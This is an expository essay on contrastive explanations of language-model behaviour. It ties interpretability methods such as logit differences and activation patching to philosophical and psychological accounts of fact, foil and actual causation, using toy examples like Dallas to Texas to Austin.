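# Contrastive explanations of what happens inside an AI model: why this step rather than that one

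## What does it mean to ask why a model did one thing rather than another?

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why P rather than Q?" It cites what made the difference and leaves out whatever P and Q would have had in common. Philosophers and psychologists developed the idea for the explanations people give one another. Researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots.

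GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continues the sentence "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) measured how much each input word influenced this choice and found that the answer depended on the alternative. The word "dog" explains why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", because dogs bark. Dogs also walk, so the choice of "barking" over "walking" is instead explained by "stop", which leads us to expect something unwelcome. When no alternative is specified, standard measures of influence usually pick out the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but this doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking", which have the same ending.

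The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened the *fact* and the alternative that did not happen the *foil*. "Barking" is the fact in both questions above, and only the foil changes. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives a similar case from image recognition. A program labels a picture as a crow. The beak, feathers and wings all count towards that label, but they don't explain why the program did not choose "magpie", since magpies have them too. A good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring. Miller adds that people are more likely to wonder about a magpie than about an emu. A foil so similar to the fact also keeps the answer short.

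People seldom state the foil in conversation. When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton replied that the money was there. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how listeners guess the foil in fifteen short scenarios. The guesses correlated more strongly with what people thought could have happened instead (0.82) than with what they would have expected beforehand (0.58). The link between such expectations and the choice of foil was much weaker in four language models. Researchers who study the inside of a network should therefore state the foil explicitly.

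### From prompt to next word

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One run from input to probabilities is a *forward pass*.

Most current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the forward pass of a transformer as a running sum. Each input token enters as a list of numbers, and the model carries that list through a stack of *layers*. Every layer contains *attention heads*, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on what is already present at the position. Both add their results to the list:

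state after a layer = state before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

This running state is the *residual stream*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position, the only one computed from the whole prompt, into a raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

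When we ask why a model chose one word rather than another, we can measure how strongly it favoured that word by the *logit difference*, which is one token's logit minus the other's. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit means nothing in absolute terms, but *e* raised to the difference between two logits gives the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies errors on standard benchmarks and keeps a case only if the wrong token's logit exceeds the right one's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token more than about 2.7 times as probable. Anything in the network that raises both logits equally has no effect on the difference. For example, the word "from" makes "-ing" verbs more likely in general, but this effect cancels out when both candidates are "-ing" verbs.

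The forward pass is also a causal structure, and an unusually convenient one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

The input X determines the first set of *activations* H₁ (the numbers that a part of the network computes on a given input), H₁ determines the second set H₂, and H₂ determines the output Y. Variables like these, with an equation for each, make up a *structural causal model*. To intervene on it, one overwrites a variable, such as H₂, leaves the later equations unchanged, and computes the new Y. The same input and the same intervention always give the same result. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls neural networks complete causal graphs, since the graph fully accounts for how an input becomes an output. Anyone with access to the model can look up the arrows in this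 graph, whereas an epidemiologist has to infer which arrows exist.

Much of the evidence about the inside of language models comes from an intervention called *activation patching*. In Mueller's example, "The manager" should continue with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The researcher runs the model on the plural prompt, stores one component's activation, and substitutes it for that component's activation in a run on the singular prompt. If the logit difference between "is" and "are" shifts substantially, the component contributed to the choice. The foil is "are", and the plural prompt supplies a case in which "are" is the right continuation. Miller, following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, calls such a case a *surrogate*, meaning a different outcome that did occur in another situation. Researchers can also overwrite an activation with zeros or random noise, but Ferrando and colleagues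 warn that this may push the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

Even a complete graph is hard to read because a single neuron typically does several unrelated jobs, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or units in the activations to which they can give a meaning such as "Texas". Chance also plays a part. The network fixes the probabilities, but a chatbot usually draws its next token at random in proportion to them. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) opens with a model that names blue as its favourite colour. If "green" had almost the same probability, the network's computation explains why both were likely, but only the random draw explains why the model output "blue" rather than "green".

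### A toy chain

Consider the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppose a model answers it in two moves. The city fixes the state, and then the state and the relation (capital) fix the output. As a structural causal model this needs two equations:

state = the state that contains the city

output = whatever stands in the named relation to that state

| City in the prompt | Relation | State | Output |
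|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | capital | Texas | Austin |
| Oakland | capital | California | Sacramento |
| El Paso | capital | Texas | Austin |
| Dallas | largest city | Texas | Houston |

The model answers Austin rather than Sacramento because the prompt names Dallas, which is in Texas. The requirement that the answer be a capital doesn't explain this choice, since Sacramento is a capital too. That requirement does explain why the model answers Austin rather than Houston, and here the city and state don't matter, since Houston is also in Texas. As the El Paso row shows, changing the city need not change the output, because in this model the city affects the output only through the state.

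The state is an intermediate step, and we can intervene on it directly. If we keep Dallas in the prompt but overwrite Texas with California, the second equation returns Sacramento.

The prompt comes from an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, who found an intermediate "Texas" step alongside a more direct route from the city to the answer. A model can also make the first move without the second. According to *MicroLens* (2026), the small open model Gemma-3-4B-it makes most of its mistakes on such prompts by stopping at the state, such as answering "Florida" for Tampa, or by repeating the city. The toy version leaves out the direct route and treats "Texas" as a single value, where a real network has thousands of numbers.

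### Where to put the contrast

At the output, the vocabulary already supplies the foils, which are the tokens the model could have produced instead. It contains tens of thousands of tokens, and the model can put only one in the next position.

One can also ask why the model arrived at Texas rather than California at the state link, in the middle of the chain. The reason is the word "Dallas" in the prompt, and the relation is irrelevant whatever the final output. An internal state has no list of alternatives, so a researcher has to produce the foil, usually by running a second prompt (such as the Oakland one) and recording what the network computes at the same position. The result depends on which position is used. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares "The capital of Japan is" with "The currency of Japan is". At the final "is", the two runs are about to produce different words, and the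 difference between their internal states reads as a list of cities on one side and of currencies on the other. At "Japan", one token earlier, both runs are about to produce "is", so that shared prediction cancels and the difference reveals more about the relation the model is applying.

A contrast between routes is harder to pose. Suppose the toy model also had a memorised connection from Dallas straight to Austin, and we asked why the computation went through Texas instead. Both routes end in Austin, so comparing the logits of Austin and Sacramento on the original prompt cannot distinguish them. We can test whether the output depended on the state by replacing Texas with California in the middle step. If the output changes to Sacramento, it did. If it stays at Austin, the shortcut was enough to produce it.

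Finally, many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) represents such a text as a question, a sequence of steps and a final response. On the toy prompt, the first step might be "Dallas is in Texas", and one can ask why the model wrote that rather than "Dallas is in Oklahoma". A written step usually takes several tokens, each with its own forward pass, and it becomes part of the input for everything that follows. It is therefore an output that may also be a cause of the answer, though the model might have reached "Austin" without it. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish written reasoning from the steps within a single forward pass. This distinction matters because the word "Texas" in the text does not establish that a "Texas" feature helped produce "Austin".

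### Advice, training and steering

Contrastive explanation is easy to confuse with advice on how to get a different result. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) imagine a software engineer whose bank turns down her mortgage application. She wants to know why, and what she can do about it. Explaining the rejection requires knowing how the decision depends on the details in her application. Advising her also requires knowing how those details depend on each other, since changing one in real life may change the rest.

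The terminology is still inconsistent. Karimi and colleagues themselves define a contrastive explanation as a changed input that would have led to a different decision, which many others would call a counterfactual explanation. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that the two are often conflated. For Yin and Neubig, a contrastive explanation concerns why the model predicted one token instead of another, and a counterfactual explanation concerns how to change the input to make the other token more likely. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which argued that people's why-questions are contrastive, uses clearer terms: "foil" for the outcome that did not happen, and "counterfactual" for the hypothetical case in which the cause is absent.

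Someone who wants "Sacramento" from the toy model can change Dallas to Oakland, or replace the whole sentence with "The capital of California is". Both changes work, but neither shows whether the original computation used Texas as an intermediate step.

An explanation can give a true reason for a refusal and still be bad advice if it leaves out other reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. A language model given the rules explains only that the assets are too high. The family reduces its assets, applies again and is refused because of the home. Arunkumar V collected explanations from 20 language models for requests that failed for several reasons. In 37% of the explanations that fully covered at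 least one true reason, changing only what the explanation cited could not have made the request succeed.

Other methods are called "contrastive" only because they use pairs. *A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (Desai, Ghose and Chakraborty, 2025) reviews contrastive learning, in which a model trains on similar and dissimilar examples and learns to represent the similar ones close together. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) includes contrastive decoding, which compares two predictions, for instance with and without a source passage, and favours the words that the passage made more likely.

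Contrastive steering comes closest to the subject, because it works on activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the usual method. A researcher runs the model on many pairs of prompts that differ in some behaviour, records the activations at one layer, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's in each pair, and averages the differences. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations as it writes pushes it towards the behaviour. This changes what the model does but doesn't explain anything it did before. A researcher can still use such a vector as an intervention to help explain an answer. For example, they can leave Dallas in the prompt, add the difference between "California" and "Texas" at the step where the model represents the state, and see whether it answers "Sacramento".

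## What do people want when they ask why, and which link of a chain do they name?

A researcher who traces how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" finds far more causes than people want to hear, and has to choose which to mention. People make the same kind of choice whenever they explain something. For *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller reviewed more than 250 publications by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain things to each other. Miller concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, that people select one or two causes out of many, and that explanations are social, since one person gives them to another and fits them to what the listener seems to believe already. Miller chose which works to present for their currency and relevance and did not pool their results, so the survey can show that an effect exists but not how large it is across studies.

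The case for contrast comes mostly from philosophers arguing from examples, but a few experiments support it. Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon had some people describe robots and others explain why a robot belonged to its category. The people describing robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining concentrated on the features that distinguish the categories. So explaining directs attention to differences, at least when people sort things into kinds. This doesn't show that every why-question has a foil, and Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that some don't. In their view, we sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and a good answer is then a causal chain without gaps.

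Psychologists have tested selection much more thoroughly, usually by giving people a short story with several causes and asking which one mattered. Selection is necessary because even a short story can contain many causes. When Denis Hilton drew the causal chain for one of them, a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, he found over 20 events and 30 causes.

The social claim draws more on theories of conversation. Hilton (1991) argues that we understand a causal question only once we know the contrast it assumes. The United States had to be at war with Japan to decide to drop the atomic bomb on it, but it would also have been at war if it had decided not to, so mentioning the war doesn't explain the decision. There is also some experimental evidence. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 participants explained outcomes without being able to see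 the state of every possible cause. They inferred the hidden states from the evidence, then cited hidden causes more often than a model built from existing theories predicted. Perhaps they wanted to share what they had worked out with the listener, or perhaps people simply find a cause more interesting when they have had to work it out.

Miller also warns that "probabilities probably don't matter", or not as much as one might expect. Tania Lombrozo described to people a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several. When they weren't told how common the diseases were, people chose the single disease. Many still chose it when the figures made the combination more likely, switching only when it was much more likely. A short causal explanation of a neural network could appeal to readers in the same way, whether or not it is correct.

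### From the bank robber to the difference condition

Willie Sutton's remark about banks entered the philosophy of explanation through Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). *Reconciling contrastive and non-contrastive explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells the story with a priest asking Sutton why he robs banks. There are countless ways of not robbing banks, and a foil narrows them down to robbing something else, or to not robbing at all. Garfinkel calls what the foil provides a "limited negation".

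Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" has no definite meaning until we add a *contrast class*, the set of alternatives that did not happen. Adam's hunger is a good answer if the alternative was throwing the apple away, but not if the alternatives were the other fruits in the garden, because any of them would have filled him. If we ask why Adam, rather than Satan, ate the apple, hunger is a good answer only if Satan wasn't hungry.

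Germund Hesslow argues that we always explain a difference between one object and others, and that we pick out the causes relevant to that difference. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire needed both the cigarette and the hay, and neither is more of a cause than the other, so only a comparison singles one out. If we compare the barn with itself on the previous day, when the hay was just as dry, the cigarette explains the fire. If we compare it with a second barn, where a cigarette fell on bare concrete, the hay explains it.

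In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis says that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, which is enormous. A car crash has among its causes an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, but also the birth of the driver's grandmother. People who disagree about "the" cause usually agree about the history and differ over which part of it matters for their purposes. We can use a contrast to say which part we want. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't explain the choice, because it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the others.

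Lewis's rule is therefore to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, if Q had happened. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects that this rule is too permissive. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Melbourne and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes the test. Yet it no longer explains why he chose Melbourne. Requiring that no invitation of any kind would have been a cause of his going to Oxford makes the rule too strict. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of any Oxford visit, so the amended rule would exclude the Monash invitation even if only Monash had invited him.

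Lipton's *difference condition* replaces the imagined history with a real one. To explain why P rather than Q, we must name a cause of P and find that no corresponding event occurred in the history of Q's not happening. So we check whether Oxford actually invited Lewis.

| Proposed reason for Melbourne rather than Oxford | Lewis: would it have been a cause of going to Oxford? | Lipton: did Oxford have a counterpart? |
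|---|---|---|
| Monash invited him and Oxford did not | No, so it explains the choice | No, so it explains the choice |
| Monash invited him and so did Oxford | No, so it explains the choice | Yes, so it does not |
| He wanted to see friends, and had friends in both places | Yes, so it does not | Yes, so it does not |

The two rules can also give different answers about a network. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas, not Oakland, is", and the model represents both Texas and California along the way and answers "Austin". On Lewis's rule, the Texas representation explains why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", because it would not have helped to produce "Sacramento". Lipton would count the California representation as its counterpart, so he would keep looking for a difference, perhaps an attention head that passed the Texas representation forward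 but not the California one. Lipton's answer is more useful here, and it is easy to check because the same forward pass produces the logits for both cities and we can inspect how it computed each.

Lipton admits that the condition is unfinished. It still needs an account of what counts as a corresponding event. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. Sometimes there is no second case to compare. Mercury rises in a thermometer rather than falling because the temperature went up, but the example has no second thermometer whose temperature stayed the same. Real cases also usually contain several differences, some of which work against each other. This is normal in a network, where many components push the logit difference up while others push it down.

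### Why we compare Smith with Jones

Many of Lipton's foils are compatible with the fact. Smith contracted paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not, though both could have. Why do we say "Smith rather than Jones", as if only one of them could have had it?

Lipton's answer is that we are really asking how Smith's past would have differed if he had stayed healthy. That question is too vague on its own, because he could have stayed healthy in many ways. Bringing in Jones makes it precise, since we hold Smith's past fixed wherever it resembles Jones's and look at the remaining differences. Jones is a surrogate in the sense introduced earlier. The same method applies to a famine in India. The drought made the difference between that year and other years, when the government's food reserves were just as low, while the low reserves made the difference between India and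 other countries that had a drought but no famine. Lipton notes that this method holds fixed even the similarities we don't know about.

Researchers rely on this when they pair the Dallas prompt with the Oakland prompt. Many prompts would make a model output "Sacramento", but most differ from the Dallas prompt in much more than the city. The Oakland prompt keeps the wording, length and relation the same, so researchers don't have to list what each contributes. But the comparison also hides any cause the two prompts share. Comparing Dallas with El Paso, for example, would completely hide the contribution of Texas.

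Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, thinks that Lipton treats two kinds of contrastive question as one. Adam cannot both eat the apple and throw it away, so a single explanation covers why he did one and not the other. The question about Smith and Jones needs two explanations, one for each man, which apply the same generalisation about syphilis to different circumstances. This seems right, and it matters when a researcher compares two prompts. The second run has its own causal history, so what caused "Sacramento" there need not be what failed to cause it in the Dallas run.

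### Is it only "why P and not Q?"

Some philosophers doubt that contrasts add anything. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means the same as "why P and not Q?", so we answer it by explaining P and explaining the absence of Q. David-Hillel Ruben takes the question to be about why P happened and why P's happening kept Q from happening. On either view, anyone who has explained P rather than Q must have explained P.

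Lipton replied with an example. He went to see *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also playing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out. If so, one can explain the contrast without explaining the fact, and the conjunction is the wrong analysis.

John Carroll, who sided with Temple, argued that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with an example in which you see someone repeatedly stick a knife into their own hand, ask why, and are told that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. This may explain why they use the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why they are stabbing themselves.

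Lipton also claimed that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. To explain why Kate rather than Frank won an essay prize, we have to say that her essay was better than his, not just that it was good. This half of the reply is weaker because, as Gijsbers points out, if Frank may have written a good essay too, then "she wrote a good essay" doesn't explain even why Kate won.

The *Jumpers* example refutes Temple's and Ruben's accounts, since both require an explanation of P, but it doesn't refute every account that does without contrasts. Christopher Hitchcock proposed that to explain P rather than Q is to explain P while taking for granted that one of the two happened. Given that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which one. Gijsbers builds on this and treats a contrastive explanation as a fragment of a full explanation, which would contain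 everything that made a difference to P. Whether we then reserve the word "explanation" for the fragments or for the whole is a matter of vocabulary.

This resolution of the dispute is sensible and fits what the logit difference measures. In the GPT-2 example, the word "from" belongs in a full explanation of "barking", but not in an explanation of "barking" rather than "crying". Temple's reading would include "from" in the second explanation too.

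Gijsbers thinks that nobody gives a full explanation of anything, since it would have to include the event's whole causal history. A forward pass is an unusual exception because its causal graph is complete, although the graph leaves out the training that produced the model. But this kind of completeness does little to explain an event. In an example Gijsbers takes from Gerhard Schurz, a man looks out of his third-floor office and sees his colleague Peter falling past the window. He wonders why, and someone tells him that Peter was falling past the fifth floor a second ago. Together with the laws of motion and the fact that nothing was in the way, this is sufficient to produce the event, but the man still doesn't understand why Peter is falling.

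### Which event in a chain people name

The philosophers' rules determine which causes an explanation can name. When several events in a chain all made a difference, people still prefer some to others, depending partly on how the events are connected. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* uses a list of five kinds of chain from Hilton and his co-workers.

| Kind of chain | How the events are connected | Example |
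|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Two events jointly bring about the outcome, in either order | Two people win if both their coins land heads |
| Coincidental | One event leads to the next this time, but not as a rule | A cigarette starts a house fire |
| Unfolding | Each event reliably brings about the next | Someone presses a switch, current flows, the lamp lights |
| Opportunity | An earlier event makes a later one possible | An electrician installs the switch that someone later presses |
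| Pre-emptive | One event gets in before another that would have done the same | A key opens the car before the remote control can |

The best-known finding is that people tend to pick out what was abnormal. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In the other he took his normal route but had left a little early. Participants imagined themselves as his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They more often changed the route when it was unusual, and the departure time when it was early. They did not simply change whichever event was least probable. Participants who took the perspective of the teenager's family instead more often changed something the teenager had done.

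People show the same tendency when they talk about causes directly. The explosion of the Challenger shuttle in 1986 required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem to explain it and the oxygen does not. Every launch takes place in oxygen, and most shuttles have sound seals. McHugh (2024), in *Causal selection and causal decision theory*, quotes Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's general claim that when an outcome requires two factors together, people are more inclined to call one of them the cause if they regard it as abnormal.

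The event people would undo is often not the one they would call the cause, because when they complete an "if only" sentence, they look for anything that would have prevented the disaster. Evidence from one of these tasks therefore gives only moderate support to a claim about the other.

People also tend to pick out *controllable* acts. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told people about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late to find his wife unconscious on the floor, and she dies. He was late because he had stopped at a bar and because of three delays he couldn't control, such as heavy traffic. Participants overwhelmingly mentally undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was usual for him. They were less ready to undo a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne then had the man choose to make several stops, such as visiting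 his parents, buying a newspaper and getting a burger. People were more likely to name the ones they thought inappropriate, like the burger. They seem to have been judging the man as much as explaining what happened.

For deliberate acts, the evidence comes from people's judgments of explanations. Hilton's group described a car accident on an icy road and varied how the ice got there. Someone had sprayed water on the road on purpose, someone had spilled it by accident, or a storm had left it there. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation, the accidental one next and the storm last. When the earlier and later events were of the same type, their order made little difference.

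McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, asked why. In four experiments on causal chains with bad outcomes, such as a forest fire, people judged how well each cause explained the outcome, how much it raised the outcome's probability and how far society could control it. They again preferred voluntary acts to physical causes. Perceived social control accounted for this preference, while measures of changed probability generally failed to predict it. Focusing on arsonists makes sense because, unlike lightning, they can be deterred.

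*Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) examined which cause people name when events unfold in a chain. People tended to name the more recent cause when all the events were physical, but if a human action came earlier in the chain, they traced the outcome through the recent cause to that action. In a second experiment, people's preferences followed their judgements of sufficiency (whether a cause was enough to produce the outcome) more closely than their judgements of covariation (how far the outcome goes along with the cause). Sufficiency also accounted for part of the preference for human actions, so blame and control do not fully explain that preference, though the earlier experiments might have suggested they did.

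The evidence on early and late events is otherwise mixed. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram had people play a teacher choosing exam questions. Those who believed the students had already studied chose easier questions than those who believed the students had yet to study. The psychologists took this to show that people find the later event easier to mentally undo, and so expect it to attract the blame. But no one in the experiment named a cause. *Explanations in Causal Chains* tested the role of early events more directly, with chains in which A always led to B and B to C in a single specimen of an unknown kind. People judged the first event, A, to be crucial for C, but less so when they learned that A failed to lead to C in other specimens of that kind. An early cause apparently counts as an explanation only if the mechanism linking it to the effect is reliable.

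Nagel and Stephan found in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations* that when a person's intentional action links the first cause to the effect, people tend to treat the action as a rival explanation rather than as the means by which the first cause worked. They therefore tend to give the first cause less credit.

### Which of these preferences make sense for layers

A layer of a network has no intentions and could not have chosen to act differently. People's preferences for naming deliberate, avoidable and improper acts as causes therefore give no reason to name layer 12 rather than layer 20. These preferences may still affect how people interpret an explanation. Someone who learns that a chain of activations led to a rude reply may trace it back to the nearest human action, such as the user's prompt or the company's choice of training data. Human actions are the right place to look if the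 question was why the company released a rude model rather than a polite one.

Control has a rough counterpart, but it depends on who is asking. A user can change the prompt, and a developer can also change the training. A researcher with full access can overwrite any activation, so control gives them no reason to name one link over another.

Choosing the most recent cause doesn't help either, because layers run in order and this rule would always lead to the last one.

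Abnormality in the statistical sense also applies to models. A researcher can record how strongly a feature activates on thousands of texts and check whether its activation on this prompt is unusual. The result depends on which texts are used. A strong "Texas" activation is rare in general but ordinary among prompts about Dallas. Choosing the reference texts is therefore another way of choosing a foil, and it needs the same care. A component that does the same thing on every prompt is like the oxygen at the launch site. The model may fail without it, but it rarely explains why the model gave this answer rather than that one.

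The preference for sufficient causes suggests an experiment in the toy model. We can write "Texas" into the run on the Oakland prompt and see whether this is enough, with everything else in place, to produce "Austin". Removing "Texas" from the Dallas run instead tests whether the answer depended on it. We can also reword the prompt many times, to imitate the specimens in *Explanations in Causal Chains*. If "Dallas" leads to "Austin" through "Texas" in only one wording, the early link is a poor explanation of anything beyond that prompt.

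Judgements of responsibility can be made numerical without any reference to intentions. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define the responsibility of a cause as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Suppose three attention heads each add 2 to the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento", and everything else in the network adds up to −3. The total is 3, and the model prefers "Austin". If we switch off one head, the total is 1 and the preference stays the same. If we switch off a second, it falls to −1 and the model prefers "Sacramento". Each head therefore needs one other change before it becomes decisive, and has a responsibility of 1/2. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested the measure on people who counted triangles in teams, where the team won or lost on the accuracy of all the counts together. It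 predicted how much responsibility participants assigned to each player better than a simple test of whether the result would have changed without that player.

The person who asked may still not be satisfied. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* Miller distinguishes between finding the causes of a decision and explaining it to someone, and says that showing a causal chain on a screen does only the first. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle argue that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will expect the agents' behaviour to be explained as human behaviour is, in terms of beliefs, desires and reasons. Someone who expects this may find "the model wanted to be helpful" more natural than an account of a "Texas" feature in a middle layer, even if only the second describes something a researcher has found in the network and tested.

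## How is a contrastive cause defined, and what does the definition say about a chain?

Lipton's difference condition depends on whether a cause of the fact has a counterpart, but Lipton left open what counts as one. Miller proposes an answer for any system we can write as variables and equations. Two events are counterparts if they are different values of the same variable, as four wings and two wings are. Miller also needs an account of ordinary causes, which comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

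### What makes an event an actual cause

A structural causal model M has two kinds of variable. Equations inside the model determine the *endogenous* variables, and factors outside it determine the *exogenous* ones. In the toy model of Dallas and Austin, the prompt is exogenous, while the city, the relation, the state and the output are endogenous. A setting of the exogenous variables is a *context*, written u, and a model with a context is a *situation*, written (M, u). If no variable influences itself by way of others, each situation has exactly one solution. The definitions below use two pieces of notation:

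(M, u) ⊨ φ means that the event φ is true in this situation.

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] φ means that φ would be true in this situation if we overwrote X with the value x.

The equations describe the program, not the world. In the 2021 version of the paper, Miller points out that an animal is a spider because of its genes, not its eight legs. But if a program classifies pictures by counting legs, the eight legs cause it to output "spider".

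The test lawyers call "but-for" counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) repeats a well-known case in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The test therefore does not count Suzy's throw as a cause, even though it broke the bottle.

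Halpern's solution is to change the supposed cause while holding some other variables at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Nothing we could hold fixed would make the bottle's fate depend on Billy's throw. In general, X = x is an *actual cause* of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions, where X may be one variable or several:

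- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the effect both happened.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and some other value x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If we change the cause and hold W fixed, the effect disappears.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

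Some causes have several parts. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist also drops a match. If the fire needed both, each is an actual cause. If either was enough, preventing the fire means removing both, so the two together form one actual cause and each is a part of it. Miller uses the term *partial cause* for any such part and also for a whole cause.

What counts as a cause depends on which variables the model contains. If the bottle story has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's throw and Billy's throw are symmetrical, and each is only a partial cause. Suzy's throw becomes a cause in its own right once we add variables for whose rock hits. If we wrote the toy model with a single equation from city and relation to output, "Texas" could not appear in any explanation. Anyone applying these definitions to a network must therefore first decide whether its variables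 are neurons, features, attention heads or whole layers.

The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of variables, because n variables have up to 2ⁿ sets that could be held fixed in AC2. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) develops approximate search methods whose precision the user can adjust.

### Miller's five clauses

Miller calls "why φ rather than ψ?" an *alternative question* when it concerns one situation and the fact φ and the foil ψ cannot both be true there. The answer is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, which gives the actual value of some variable and the value that would have gone with the foil. The pair is a *contrastive alternative cause* if it meets five conditions:

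- CAC1: X = x is a partial cause of φ in (M, u).
- CAC2: ψ is false in (M, u).
- CAC3: there is some intervention W ← w after which X = y is a partial cause of ψ.
- CAC4: X = x and X = y have no event in common.
- CAC5: X is maximal. No larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

(Miller prints u′ instead of u in CAC2, which looks like a slip.)

CAC4 is the difference condition. CAC3 requires the foil to be possible in the model. If it isn't, no pair qualifies as a contrastive cause, and Miller thinks the right reply is that the foil could not have happened.

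Miller's example is a program that identifies small creatures from five features.

| Output | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program outputs "unknown" for any other combination. Suppose it labels a picture "bee", and someone asks why it did not say "fly". All five features are actual causes of "bee", because changing any one of them would have produced a different output. Three of them (the legs, the eyes and the compound eyes) would have had the same values for a fly, so they fail CAC4. Two pairs remain:

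⟨stinger, no stinger⟩

⟨four wings, two wings⟩

Someone who has seen only the wings can give the second answer without knowing everything that led to "bee". Miller counts this against Temple's view.

Halpern and Miller both admit that they cannot prove that a definition of this kind is right. Miller instead shows that his definition has properties one would expect. By Theorem 1, if we take as many contrastive causes of a fact and foil as are consistent with each other, and give every variable in them its foil value, the foil becomes true and the fact becomes false. For example, removing the bee's stinger and two of its wings makes the program output "fly". The theorem doesn't guarantee this result for a single cause, and removing only the stinger makes the program output "unknown".

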